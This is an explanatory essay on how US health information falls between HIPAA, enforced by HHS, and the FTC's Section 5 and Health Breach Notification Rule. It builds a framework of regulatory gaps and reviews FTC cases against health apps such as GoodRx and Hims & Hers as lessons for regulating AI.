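# What health data enforcement shows about AI risks that fall between sectoral regulators

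## Who regulates health information in the United States

No single law in the United States protects health information wherever it goes. The best-known health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and the contractors who handle data for them, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it. Most health apps and wearable devices fall outside HIPAA. Their makers answer mainly to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that was not written for any particular industry. Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem, because a general-purpose chatbot can discuss a diagnosis, a loan and a lease in one conversation, while separate agencies oversee medicine, lending and housing. AI policymakers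 therefore have reason to look at how the arrangement for health apps has worked.

### Sectoral and horizontal regulators

A sectoral regulator is an agency whose authority covers one industry, product type or kind of firm. HHS is a sectoral regulator when it enforces HIPAA, because it must establish that the law covers the kind of firm responsible for a leak of medical records before it can act. A horizontal regulator has authority over a technology or activity in every industry. The FTC comes close to this. It can pursue false claims by a mattress company and an app developer under the same provision, but Congress exempted a few industries, such as banks and airlines.

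A sectoral agency knows its industry and can write specific rules for it, e.g. that a hospital may share a patient's record for treatment, payment and its own operations without first getting the patient's authorization. But those rules don't cover firms outside the industry, which may be doing much the same thing with the same information. A horizontal agency has far fewer such limits, but its rules have to be general enough to apply to unrelated products such as mattresses.

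### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA's duties fall first on *covered entities*, which are health plans (insurers, company health plans, Medicare and Medicaid), health care clearinghouses (which convert billing data from one format to another) and certain health care providers. According to HHS, a doctor, clinic or pharmacy is covered only if it transmits information electronically in connection with a transaction for which HHS has adopted a standard, such as an insurance claim. A therapist who takes cash and never files a claim can be outside HIPAA. A clinic that hires a billing service to file its claims is covered, because the service acts on the clinic's behalf.

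The second group is *business associates*. *Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), describes them as outside parties that create, receive, maintain or transmit protected health information on a covered entity's behalf. Typical examples are billing companies, data analysts, and lawyers and accountants whose work requires them to see patient data. The definition also covers subcontractors, so if a billing company hires a cloud host to store the records, the host is a business associate too. Covered entities must sign a written contract with each business associate that specifies what the associate may do, and HHS can hold the associate directly liable under parts of the rules.

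The information these firms must protect is called *protected health information*. It must relate to a person's past, present or future health, to their care, or to payment for that care. It must also identify the person or give a reasonable basis for identifying them, and a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse must have created or received it. It can be in any medium, including paper charts and databases. Exclusions include student education records, the employment records that a hospital keeps about its own staff, and information about anyone who died more than 50 years ago.

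Under HIPAA, information that meets that definition is protected only while one of the firms the law lists, or someone working for one, has it. The law creates duties only for those firms. The definition can mislead a newcomer because it sounds as though the protection is a property of the data. Its wording even covers health information that an ordinary employer receives, but HIPAA puts no duty on the employer because employers are not covered entities.

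The limits of the HIPAA privacy rule come from the statute. Congress wrote this part of HIPAA around electronic insurance transactions and named the three kinds of organization that conduct them. When HHS drafted the rule in 2000, several commenters, particularly worried about marketing firms and employers, urged it to cover everyone who holds identifiable health information. HHS replied, in a response reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, that its jurisdiction stopped at the three listed groups. Once information leaves those groups, their business associates and a few related parties, HHS wrote, it "is no longer afforded protection under this rule." The department again called for comprehensive federal legislation "to eliminate such gaps." Its current guidance also lists employers and life insurers among those it cannot regulate under the privacy rule.

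Patients can themselves move their health information outside HIPAA's protection. HIPAA gives them a right to copies of their records and lets them direct a hospital to send the records to an app they choose. HHS explains in *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual's request to transmit…* that if the app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, the information it receives is "no longer subject to the protections of the HIPAA Rules."

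Federal protection is fairly detailed for health information held by organizations that HIPAA covers. HHS's privacy rule limits how they use and disclose the information, its security rule sets standards for safeguarding electronic records, and its breach rule requires notice when safeguards fail. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces all three rules, and the Department of Justice handles criminal penalties. When a company that HIPAA doesn't cover holds the data, it is unclear whether people have any right even to see it, according to HHS's 2016 report to Congress, *Examining Oversight of the Privacy & Security of Health Data*.

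### Section 5: deception and unfairness

Beyond that boundary, the general law that applies is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and the FTC can plead either or both.

The test for deception comes from a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress to explain how it read the law. It has three elements:

- The company must have said, left out or done something that would probably mislead its customers.
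- The FTC judges this from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller is targeting a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the standard is a reasonable member of that group.
- The misleading claim, silence or conduct must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about the product.

An app for people with high blood pressure might promise in its privacy policy never to share readings, then pass them to an advertising network. The promise would be false, a reasonable user would believe it, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. The agency does not have to find a user who was fooled, only show that the practice is likely to mislead. A correction in the fine print might not protect the company either, because, according to the 1983 letter, accurate text may fail to cure a false headline when reasonable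 people may read only the headline.

If the app had made no promise, the FTC could still argue that its silence was a misleading omission or that the practice was unfair. In a 1980 statement, the FTC set three conditions for an injury to consumers to count as unfair, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1994. The injury must be substantial, benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. The last condition is easy to meet for the silent app, since users could hardly avoid a transfer they couldn't see. On the second, the company would probably argue that advertising benefits consumers by keeping the app free. The first is harder to meet in privacy cases generally, because the exposure of a blood pressure reading rarely costs anyone a definite sum of money.

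Section 5 leaves out much of what HIPAA contains, including a list of permitted uses of health data and a right of access. An app that clearly tells its users it sells their readings, and gets their agreement, may well comply with Section 5. In a 2016 report, HHS told Congress that FTC oversight does not match HIPAA in either the type or the level of protection.

### The Health Breach Notification Rule

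One federal rule specifically covers health information outside HIPAA, and Congress meant it to be temporary. By 2009 companies were offering "personal health records," online repositories where people could collect their own medical information, and devices such as pedometers and blood pressure cuffs that could send readings to them. Many of these companies had no duties under HIPAA. That year's economic stimulus law, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, promoted health information technology and required HHS to study what privacy and security rules such companies should follow and to report by February 2010. According to the FTC (2009), the commission was to make the companies notify customers of breaches in the meantime. The HHS study came out in 2016, about six years late, and the interim rule is still in force.

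The same 2009 law set up a parallel scheme under HHS for covered entities and business associates. A firm acting only in one of those roles follows the HHS breach rule and is not subject to the FTC's rule.

The FTC's rule covers three kinds of firm. The first is the vendor of a personal health record. The rule, as amended in 2024, defines this as an electronic record of identifiable health information that has the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources and is "managed, shared, and controlled by or primarily for the individual." The second is the related entity, such as the maker of a fitness tracker that sends readings to another company's app. The third is the service provider that handles the data for either of them, such as a storage or billing company.

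The multiple-sources condition has odd effects. The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) gives the example of a health advice site where people log in, type in their symptoms and receive possible diagnoses. If the user is the site's only source of information, the site is not a personal health record and the rule does not apply. If the site adds a feature that collects the user's location, the rule applies, even though the sensitive part of the data is the same.

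What sets off the duty is an acquisition of unsecured (in practice, unencrypted) health information without the person's authorization. A hack or a stolen laptop can qualify, and so can a company's own decision to share. The FTC, in its guide for businesses, gives the case of a firm that sends users' medical information and mobile identifiers to an ad network without first getting consent. After a breach, vendors and related entities must notify:

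- each affected person, without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery;
- the FTC, at the same time if the breach affects 500 or more people, and otherwise within 60 days after the end of the calendar year;
- prominent local media, if it affects 500 or more residents of one state or territory.

A service provider notifies its client of a breach, and the client notifies everyone else who must be told. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $53,088 each. The rule requires only notification, so it does not limit what a company may collect or set a security standard, though companies have some incentive to avoid breaches they would be embarrassed to report.

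### One blood pressure reading, four holders

A hospital might store a patient's blood pressure reading in software that an outside company runs. If the patient later asks the hospital to send the reading to a fitness app, the app might pass it to an advertiser.

| Who holds the reading | Law that applies | Agency that enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | HIPAA | HHS |
| Hospital's software contractor | HIPAA, as a business associate | HHS |
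| Fitness app | Section 5 and usually the Health Breach Notification Rule | FTC |
| Advertiser | Section 5 and sometimes the Health Breach Notification Rule | FTC |

Two other bodies of law also apply. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, including software, based on their intended medical use, so an app that controls the inflation of a blood pressure cuff can be a medical device regardless of who holds the readings. States have their own consumer protection laws, and HHS estimated in 2016 that about half also had health privacy rules that went further than HIPAA for particular conditions or groups of patients.

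The hospital is a provider that bills electronically, so the reading is protected health information and the HHS rules apply in full. If the contractor discovers a breach, it must tell the hospital, which must tell the patient. But if the contractor also sells an app directly to the public, the FTC's rule covers that side of the business, and a single breach that affects both sets of customers can trigger duties to both agencies.

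Whether HIPAA covers the app also depends on whom the app acts for. If the hospital offered it to patients as the hospital's own service, the app would be a business associate and HIPAA would still apply. In this example the patient picked the app, so HIPAA does not apply, even though the same reading is in the hospital's file. Section 5 applies to what the app's maker says about the reading and does with it. Because the app can take in data from the hospital as well as from the user, it very likely counts as a personal health record under the FTC's breach rule. A diary app that connects to nothing else, and into which the patient types the reading by hand, would be subject only to Section 5.

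When the app passes the reading to the advertiser without the patient's authorization, it has had a breach and must send the notices. The advertiser's duties depend on what it does with the data. In the FTC's 2024 examples, a firm that uses the information under contract for the app's benefit is a service provider, while one that offers its services through the app for its own purposes is a related entity, which must itself notify people if it suffers a breach. A company that buys a list of people with high blood pressure and has never dealt with the app doesn't clearly fit either description. The FTC's remaining option is Section 5, but a deception case is hard to build against a company that never promised the patient anything.

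## What it means for a harm to have no responsible regulator

HHS is the responsible regulator when a hospital leaks a list of its patients with high blood pressure. If a marketing company buys a similar list from an app and resells it, it is doubtful that any agency is responsible, although the people on the list may be no better off. Explaining exactly what is missing in the second case requires first defining what makes an agency responsible for a harm.

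A harm is *owned* when at least one agency meets three conditions:

- It has legal authority over the firm and the conduct that cause the harm.
- It has adequate tools, meaning that it can prevent the harm or penalize it enough to discourage it, e.g. by writing rules, inspecting firms or imposing fines.
- It is responsible for not acting, meaning that others can identify this as the agency's job and hold it to account for neglecting it.

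An *unowned harm* is one for which no agency meets all three conditions. Owned harms still happen, as when a hospital loses records, but the patients have an agency to complain to. Ownership also depends on who causes the harm, so losing the same records can be an owned harm if a hospital does it and an unowned harm if a marketing company does.

Statutes usually spell out an agency's authority and tools, but its responsibility is harder to find. Responsibility is strongest when a law requires an agency to take a specific step by a certain date, because a court can then order the agency to comply. Most enforcement carries no such requirement. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Heckler v. Chaney*, courts generally won't review an agency's choice not to bring a case, so the pressure has to come from Congress, the president or the press. Even when a law sets deadlines, agencies can miss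 them. The Dodd-Frank Act, which reorganized financial regulation in 2010 after the financial crisis, contained more deadlines than Congress had imposed in all of the 1990s, and *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen 2014) found that agencies had missed the overwhelming majority by then.

### The four kinds of gap

Each missing condition produces its own kind of gap, and a lack of responsibility can produce two.

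A *scope gap* exists when no agency's statute reaches the firm or the conduct. Before 2010 the Federal Reserve supervised companies that owned banks, but no agency had clear authority to supervise a large financial company without a bank for the danger its collapse would pose to others. Dodd-Frank addressed this by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place such a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary. Most of the Council's ten voting members head existing financial agencies.

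A *powers gap* exists when an agency can reach the conduct but lacks the tools to prevent or penalize it. The Council has this problem with safety standards. Its main job is to identify threats to financial stability, but Gersen notes that it can only recommend standards to the Federal Reserve. If the Federal Reserve declines, the Council cannot impose them itself.

An *attention gap* exists when an agency has the authority and the tools but does not use them. The Environmental Protection Agency refused for years to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It said that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to do so, and that it would not regulate them even if it had the authority. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did cover greenhouse gases.

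An *assignment gap* exists when several agencies could act and none is answerable for failing to. Before the government reorganized the disaster response system, dozens of federal agencies ran parts of it (Gersen 2011, *Designing Agencies*). In a system like that, every agency can do its part adequately while a flooded town waits for help, and no single agency is to blame for the delay.

An agency's own account of its limits is weak evidence about which kind of gap it has left. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said for many years that it had no authority over tobacco, then claimed some. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the FDA had none. The EPA had also said that it lacked authority, but only the FDA turned out to have a real scope gap.

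### Why several possible regulators may all do nothing

*The Regulatory Commons* (Buzbee 2003) gives reasons to expect assignment gaps to be common. Early economic theories of bureaucracy assumed that agencies always want more territory, which would make such gaps rare. The name alludes to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gets the whole benefit of an extra cow and bears only part of the damage. In a regulatory commons, several bodies share the opportunity to regulate, and they tend to underuse it.

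Suburban sprawl is one example. Zoning boards approve the houses, highway departments build the roads, and environmental agencies regulate some of the pollution. Suppose an official at one environmental agency is deciding whether to spend two years on a rule to limit sprawl. Few people will blame the agency if sprawl continues, because so many others contributed to it. The highway department, which the official can't control, could also undo the rule's effect with one new interchange and make the agency look ineffective. The likely credit is small and the risk is considerable, so the official picks another project. Officials elsewhere face the same choice. Drawing on behavioral economics, Buzbee adds that departures from the status quo are especially unattractive in this setting.

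People who want a rule have a similar difficulty. Gersen points out that when it is unclear which agency is responsible, interest groups have to monitor several, which makes influencing any of them more expensive.

Buzbee's theory about incentives doesn't establish how often those incentives prevail, but it is at least compatible with the evidence on agencies' motives. In Gersen's survey of the research, the idea that agencies seek to build empires has only mixed support, and an agency may well avoid a field that is controversial or would bring it into conflict with other agencies.

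Agencies with shared authority also hold back for good reasons. In *Duplicative Delegations*, Marisam found that many provisions of federal law could reasonably be read as giving the same authority to different agencies. If every agency used all of that authority, their work would often overlap and conflict. Holding back is a sensible division of labor when one agency takes on the problem, but it leaves an assignment gap when none does. The two situations can be hard to tell apart from outside until somebody gets hurt, because most of the agencies are doing nothing in both.

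In a 2006 essay, and again in *Designing Agencies*, Gersen describes how Congress divides up a field by statute. It chooses whether to give authority to one agency or several (*exclusivity*), and whether that authority covers the whole field or part of it (*completeness*). Two agencies with authority over the same thing have *overlapping* jurisdiction. Where neither has authority, there is *underlap*, which is the same as a scope gap. HIPAA is an incomplete grant of authority because it leaves out most apps.

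It is often unclear whether two agencies, one or none have authority over something, and Gersen observes that doubt about whether two agencies have it is closely related to doubt about whether neither does. A field that seems to have two regulators may therefore have none. Gersen also suggests that Congress might leave a boundary unclear on purpose, so that agencies compete to develop expertise and claim authority. Gersen wrote when courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so the strategy is less promising now because an agency that claims uncertain authority is more likely to lose it in court.

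### Overlap, weak enforcement and deliberate choices

Overlap is in one sense the reverse of a gap, because more than one agency can deal with the harm. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) litigating against each other in federal court over which had jurisdiction. In 2013 an appeals court sided with the CFTC in a dispute of this kind and threw out a $30 million fine the energy commission had imposed on a natural gas trader. Such fights are wasteful, but two agencies claimed jurisdiction over the trader's conduct, and an overlap becomes an assignment gap only when every agency holds back.

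Weak enforcement is harder to separate from a gap. Enforcement is weak when an agency has staff working on a harm but brings only a few cases a year, too slowly and for penalties that are too small. If an agency with the same powers has no staff, rule or cases on the harm, it has left an attention gap. The difference is one of degree, but it affects which remedy is likely to work. A larger budget could well fix weak enforcement, but an agency that has never treated the harm as its job may spend the extra money on something else.

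Lawmakers may also decide that a harm is better left alone, perhaps because regulation would cost more than it saved. In that case Congress has made a decision that voters can hold against it, and it would be misleading to call the result a gap. Three things together are good evidence of a deliberate choice:

- Lawmakers knew about the conduct and the harm it could do.
- They had a concrete way to cover it in front of them, such as a bill or an agency's proposal.
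- They took a step to leave it out, such as writing an exemption into the statute.

Swaps, which are private contracts that let firms trade financial risks, pass this test. In 1998 the CFTC publicly asked whether it should regulate them more closely. Two years later Congress passed a law that kept most swaps outside the authority of both the CFTC and the securities regulator. Even if Congress chose badly, it had considered the question. It largely reversed that choice in Dodd-Frank.

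The FTC Act's exemptions for banks and airlines look similar but are different, because Congress was leaving those industries to other regulators.

The test is hardest to apply when Congress knows about a harm and does nothing. HHS asked for broader health privacy legislation in 2000, and Congress has still not extended HIPAA to apps. A failed bill shouldn't count as the third kind of evidence, because a bill can fail when members run out of time or disagree about another provision, not only when most of them oppose it. The test is also hard to apply to old statutes. Congress named the three kinds of covered entity in 1996, before smartphone apps existed, so it couldn't have decided to exclude them. In 2009 it addressed health records outside HIPAA, but only with the temporary breach rule, which suggests that it meant to return to the subject.

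One cannot safely infer what Congress wanted from how it assigned authority. Gersen thinks some unclear boundaries may be strategic, while Marisam found that duplicate grants of authority are generally unintentional or a side effect of other aims. Where the record is unclear, it seems better to assume the gap is unintended, because lawmakers who did mean to leave the harm alone can say so.

### Does overlap protect against gaps?

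One objection to worrying about gaps is that the obvious way to avoid them, giving several agencies authority over the same harm, has its own costs. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova measured some of these by analyzing the text of the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily record of its rules and notices. They found that when several agencies oversee one issue, firms have higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth, and small firms are more likely to leave the industry. According to their abstract, reproduced in *Rethinking regulatory fragmentation* (2025), redundancy explains part of this, but inconsistency between agencies explains more. These costs to firms have to be weighed against any harm the extra oversight prevented.

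The case for overlap is that it works as insurance. Gersen compares it to putting more than one engine on an airliner. If two agencies work independently and each would miss a given harm 30% of the time, both would miss it only 9% of the time. Overlap also makes regulatory capture more expensive, because an industry has to capture more agencies. Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, add that American banks have some choice over their main regulator, so a bank can choose the weakest if that agency's jurisdiction is exclusive. They suggest that Congress might have done better in 2010 to create more overlap than to improve coordination among the agencies.

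*The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that regulatory overlap spreads risk much as a diversified portfolio does, so lawmakers should want more of it when they can't predict what they will need to regulate. Lee (2019) is more cautious about overlap, and warns that a division of jurisdiction that keeps an agency's internal coordination costs low can open gaps that end in crises, but also treats duplication and conflict between agencies as drawbacks.

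Unlike engines, however, agencies can do less when they know another agency is covering the same harm. Suppose each of the two agencies relies on the other and now misses the harm 60% of the time. Both then miss it 36% of the time, which is worse than having one agency. In a model by the political scientist Michael Ting, which Gersen describes, a second agency helps when the agencies' aims are far from those of Congress, but when their aims are close to those of Congress, each relies on the other's work and the results are worse than with one.

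Accepting overlap between regulators therefore reduces some gaps more than others. A second agency can cover firms that the first cannot reach and step in when the first fails. But adding one does much less to close assignment gaps, and can even create them if Congress does not say which agency is responsible for the result.

### Four questions for placing a harm

Readers can place a harm by asking the following questions, in order, about that harm and one kind of firm. The order matters because a failure early in the list makes the later answers irrelevant. For example, there is little point in urging an agency to pay more attention to firms it has no authority over. The answers, particularly to the last question, can change even if the law doesn't, since an agency that took up a harm by choice can drop it under new leadership.

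1. Does any agency's statute reach the firm and the conduct? If not, there is a scope gap, unless lawmakers deliberately left the conduct out.
2. Does any agency with that authority also have the tools to prevent or penalize the harm? If not, there is a powers gap, unless lawmakers deliberately withheld the tools.
3. Is it clear which agency has to answer if nothing happens? If only one agency could act, the answer is yes. If several could and none of them is answerable, there is an assignment gap.
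4. Does that agency use its authority and tools against the harm? If not, there is an attention gap. If it does so badly, the harm has an owner and the problem is weak enforcement.

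## What the FTC did about health apps, 2021 to 2026

Between January 2021 and July 2026 the FTC took action against seven companies it accused of passing users' health information to advertising and analytics firms: Flo Health, GoodRx, BetterHelp, Easy Healthcare (maker of the Premom app), Monument, Cerebral and Hims & Hers. The first six settled. Companies that settle with the FTC normally admit nothing, and Hims & Hers is contesting its case in court, so most of the public record is the FTC's version of events.

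In all seven cases, the FTC's central allegation was that the company itself shared users' data after telling them it would stay private, not that hackers took it. The companies shared the data mostly to advertise more cheaply or to measure how people used their products.

### How the data reached advertisers

The phone apps Flo and Premom shared user data through software development kits, which are packages of ready-made code that Facebook, Google and smaller analytics firms supply to app makers. The app maker chooses which user actions the code reports and what to name each one. Flo, a period and pregnancy tracker, chose descriptive names, so when a user told the app she was pregnant, Facebook received an event with "pregnancy" in its name, along with an identifier for her phone.

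Websites more often use a *tracking pixel*, which is code on a page that reports a visitor's actions to an advertising company. Hims & Hers (Hims) sells prescription drugs online by subscription. In the unredacted version of its complaint, the FTC (2026) alleged that Hims reported to Meta, Facebook's parent company, about 8 million times that a visitor had opened an account to seek a particular treatment or submitted a medical questionnaire. The reports included the visitor's email and IP addresses and often a code word for the treatment, such as "Apollo" for mental health. According to the FTC, Meta's internal messages included the meanings of the code words.

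Hims sent these reports through a pixel and through Meta's Conversions API, which connects an advertiser's own systems directly to Meta's. Anyone with some technical skill can visit a site and record what a pixel makes their browser send, but outsiders can't see traffic between two companies' servers.

Customer lists are just as hard to observe. A company uploads its customers' email addresses, and the platform matches them to its own users. The company can then advertise to those people or ask the platform to find others who resemble them. BetterHelp, an online therapy service, uploaded more than 7 million addresses to Facebook in 2017 and 2018, and Facebook matched over 4 million to accounts. BetterHelp had scrambled the addresses first, which would have hidden them from a thief, but Facebook could scramble its own users' addresses the same way and compare the results.

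The FTC alleged that Hims uploaded lists totaling about 14 million email addresses to Meta between September 2020 and June 2023, and that Meta matched about 10 million of them. The number of people is probably smaller, since one customer can appear on several lists. Claims Journal's *Hims Seeks Dismissal of FTC Suit Over User Data, Subscriptions* (2026) reported roughly 2.6 million subscribers, but the lists also included people who had only opened an account, which would help explain the difference. Hims gave the lists names such as "All Time Hims ED Purchasers" (ED is erectile dysfunction), so an address on that list reveals a likely medical condition even though no medical record was shared.

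### Six settlements, 2021 to 2024

**Flo Health.** The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2019 that Flo was sending data about users' periods and pregnancies to Facebook. The FTC announced a settlement with Flo in January 2021. It alleged that since 2016 Flo had shared health data with Facebook, Google and two smaller analytics firms while promising to keep it private, and that Flo stopped only after the story prompted hundreds of complaints. The claims were for deception under Section 5, and some concerned Flo's statements that it followed a data transfer agreement between the US and Europe. Flo paid nothing, but it had to notify affected users, tell the recipients to destroy the data, get consent before sharing health information again and submit to an outside review of its privacy practices.

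**GoodRx** offers discount coupons for prescription drugs and, at the time, also ran a telehealth service. Consumer Reports showed in February 2020 that GoodRx's site was sending the names of drugs people looked up to Google, Facebook and others. The FTC alleged that the sharing ran from 2017 to 2020 and covered prescriptions, health conditions and contact details. GoodRx also uploaded lists of people who had bought particular drugs, including heart and blood pressure medicines, to show them health advertisements on Facebook. In February 2023 the FTC charged GoodRx with deception, unfairness and violating the Health Breach Notification Rule. It was the first company charged under that rule. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million civil penalty. Its order went further than Flo's by banning the sharing of health data for most advertising, even with users' consent.

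**BetterHelp.** People signing up for therapy answered a questionnaire about their mental health, next to assurances that their answers would stay private. Jezebel, a news site, reported in February 2020 that BetterHelp shared data with advertisers. In March 2023, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had given email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire answers to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest, and charged it with both deception and unfairness. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for partial customer refunds and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. The FTC did not charge it under the breach rule.

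**Premom.** The International Digital Accountability Council, a nonprofit that tests apps, warned in August 2020 that this ovulation tracker was sending data to companies in China. The FTC alleged that the app's developer, Easy Healthcare, had also broken its promises by sharing users' fertility information with Google and AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics firm. The May 2023 settlement was the second under the breach rule. Easy Healthcare paid a $100,000 civil penalty and a total of $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia, which had investigated alongside the FTC. The order bans the company from sharing health data for advertising.

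The FTC announced settlements with the telehealth companies Monument and Cerebral within a week of each other in April 2024. In December 2022, the news organizations The Markup and STAT had reported that many of the 50 telehealth websites they tested were sending patients' information to large technology companies. Four senators wrote to Monument and Cerebral about the findings early in 2023, and that spring both companies told patients that tracking tools on their sites had disclosed patient data.

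The FTC alleged that Monument, an alcohol addiction treatment service, had used pixels and similar tools to send Meta and Google data on as many as 84,000 people, including event names that showed which kind of treatment some had paid for. Cerebral, a mental health service, had shared data on nearly 3.2 million people with LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others. It had also mailed more than 6,000 patients postcards that could reveal their treatment to anyone who handled the mail.

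Against both Monument and Cerebral, the FTC used Section 5 together with a 2018 law against deceptive marketing of addiction treatment, which allows civil penalties. It added a subscription billing claim against Cerebral. The FTC suspended Monument's $2.5 million penalty and all but $2 million of Cerebral's $10 million penalty because the companies couldn't pay. Cerebral also owed $5.1 million for refunds. Both companies accepted bans on disclosing health information for advertising, though Cerebral's ban had narrow exceptions.

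The orders became stricter between 2021 and 2024. Flo could keep sharing health data if users agreed, while the later companies generally could not share it for advertising at all. Most of the complaints list Facebook and Google as recipients of the data, but the FTC did not sue them or any other recipient in the seven cases.

### A breach rule unused for thirteen years

The FTC formally began enforcing the Health Breach Notification Rule on February 22, 2010, but brought no case under it until GoodRx, almost thirteen years later.

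When the FTC opened a routine review of the rule in May 2020, it said it had never had reason to enforce the rule because most companies in the market had turned out to be HIPAA covered entities or their business associates. On that view, the rule applied to online repositories for a person's medical records, which had never become popular. Google closed its version in 2012. Health apps had meanwhile become common. The FTC received 26 comments on the review, many of which urged it to make clear that the rule covered apps, and none opposed doing so. Some health insurers argued that they unfairly faced stricter notification duties than app makers holding the same information.

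The FTC's settlement with Flo brought the question to a head. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, said that the agency should have charged Flo under the breach rule as well. In September 2021, after a change of leadership, the commission voted 3-2 to issue a policy statement taking the position that the rule already covered most health apps. It reasoned as follows:

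1. The rule protects information that a "health care provider" has created or received.
2. The rule borrows its definition of provider from the Social Security Act, where it includes anyone who furnishes "health care services or supplies."
3. An app that helps people manage their health furnishes health care services, so its maker is a provider and the information in the app is protected.
4. The app counts as a personal health record if it can draw information from more than one source, even if one of them is only the phone's calendar.
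5. A company that shares the information without permission has had a breach, whether or not anyone broke in.

The third step is the most contestable. It uses the same definition of "health care provider" as HIPAA, and few people would apply that term to a period tracker. On the FTC's reading, the maker of a period tracker is a provider under the breach rule but still falls outside HIPAA because it never bills an insurer.

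Commissioners Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented. They objected, among other things, that the commission should have finished its ongoing review of the rule instead of announcing a broad new reading in a policy statement. The objection had some force, because a policy statement isn't binding law and companies had spent a decade with little reason to think the rule applied to them. But commenters in the review had already broadly supported covering apps, and the FTC would still have had to prove a violation of the rule itself to penalize a company. No court tested the reading, because GoodRx and Easy Healthcare both settled.

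The 2024 amendments wrote most of this reading into the rule. They passed on another 3-2 vote and took effect on July 29. The two commissioners who voted no argued that the rule went beyond what Congress had authorized. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the FTC.

In September 2026 the commission withdrew the 2021 statement. It wrote in its *Rescission of Policy Statement* that the statement was contentious from the start, provided little benefit and had been superseded by the 2024 rule, and that withdrawing it served the president's deregulatory agenda. The withdrawal changes little for a company sharing data today, because the amended rule still stands and breaking it carries the same penalties. It could matter more for conduct before July 29, 2024, where the FTC would have to rely on the older text without its own published interpretation. The commission's 2026 majority is also less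 attached to the rule than the majority that wrote it.

Whether the FTC's thirteen years without using the rule were an attention gap depends on how one reads the original text. If it always covered apps, as the 2021 majority held, the FTC neglected the rule. If it didn't, the FTC had a scope gap for breach notices, which it closed in 2024. The agency could have brought deception cases under Section 5 throughout, but it brought none against a health app for sharing data with advertisers until Flo. That looks more like an attention gap, though there was less to police in 2010, when health apps were new.

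### The case against Hims & Hers

The FTC, Utah and the Los Angeles County counsel, acting for California, sued Hims on July 29, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the agency had announced only one other new privacy case under Section 5 since its leadership changed in January 2025, a settlement with the dating app OkCupid. The two remaining commissioners had said they preferred to enforce specific privacy statutes. Hims was the first of the seven health companies to go to court instead of settling.

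The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes Hims as neither a pharmacy nor a medical provider. Hims owns or hires pharmacies, contracts with doctors and nurse practitioners, and passes information between them and its customers. Customers answer 25 to 50 questions about their medical history, and a contracted clinician decides whether to prescribe. As an intermediary, Hims is not a HIPAA provider in its own right, though a patient could easily mistake it for a doctor's office. Whether it is a business associate depends on its arrangements with the clinicians and on whether they are covered entities.

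The FTC's privacy claims rest on what Hims told the public. Until at least August 2023, Hims said on its homepage that only the medical providers handling a customer's care would see sensitive information. It advertised the service as private, and influencers it paid called it discreet. According to the FTC, Hims began sharing data with Meta by March 2020 and kept sharing data with advertising platforms until at least May 2024. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, received five lists containing more than a million addresses. Hims also had pixels from at least 13 other companies on its site, including Google, TikTok and Reddit, and the FTC alleged that many of these also captured health information.

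The rest of the complaint is about billing. The FTC alleged that Hims advertised free consultations and then, in most cases, charged people for a prescription subscription before they had spoken to a clinician or learned which drug they would get. It also alleged that Hims made subscriptions hard to cancel. In 2023 Hims briefly let people cancel in its mobile app, then removed the feature after cancellations rose.

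For these practices the FTC relied on both Section 5 and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law on subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. ROSCA requires the seller to disclose all material terms before taking payment details, get informed consent and offer a simple way to cancel. One ROSCA count alleges that Hims failed to disclose material terms, including its sharing of health information with advertisers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) called the complaint an attempt to expand what counts as a material term. If the court accepts the FTC's reading, a subscription company that hides its data sharing would violate ROSCA, which has stronger remedies for a first offense than Section 5 does.

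The complaint has no count under the Health Breach Notification Rule, although the alleged conduct closely resembles GoodRx's. The FTC has not said why. Timing is one likely factor. The sharing the FTC could document ended about two months before the amended rule took effect, so the agency would have had to argue that the 2009 text covered Hims. Hims could also have claimed that the rule did not apply to at least some of the data because it handled that data as a HIPAA business associate. Ferguson's vote against the 2024 amendments may also have influenced the decision.

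Leaving out the breach rule probably made the FTC's task harder in one respect. Under that rule, the issue is whether users authorized the sharing, and the FTC has maintained since 2009 that a disclosure buried in a long privacy policy doesn't give them a meaningful choice. Under Section 5, the FTC has to show that Hims misled reasonable customers, and Hims's main defense is its privacy policy. Zweifel-Keegan quotes the May 2023 version, which said Hims might share "sensitive personal information such as health data" with advertising partners and gave the example of people reading about erectile dysfunction treatments.

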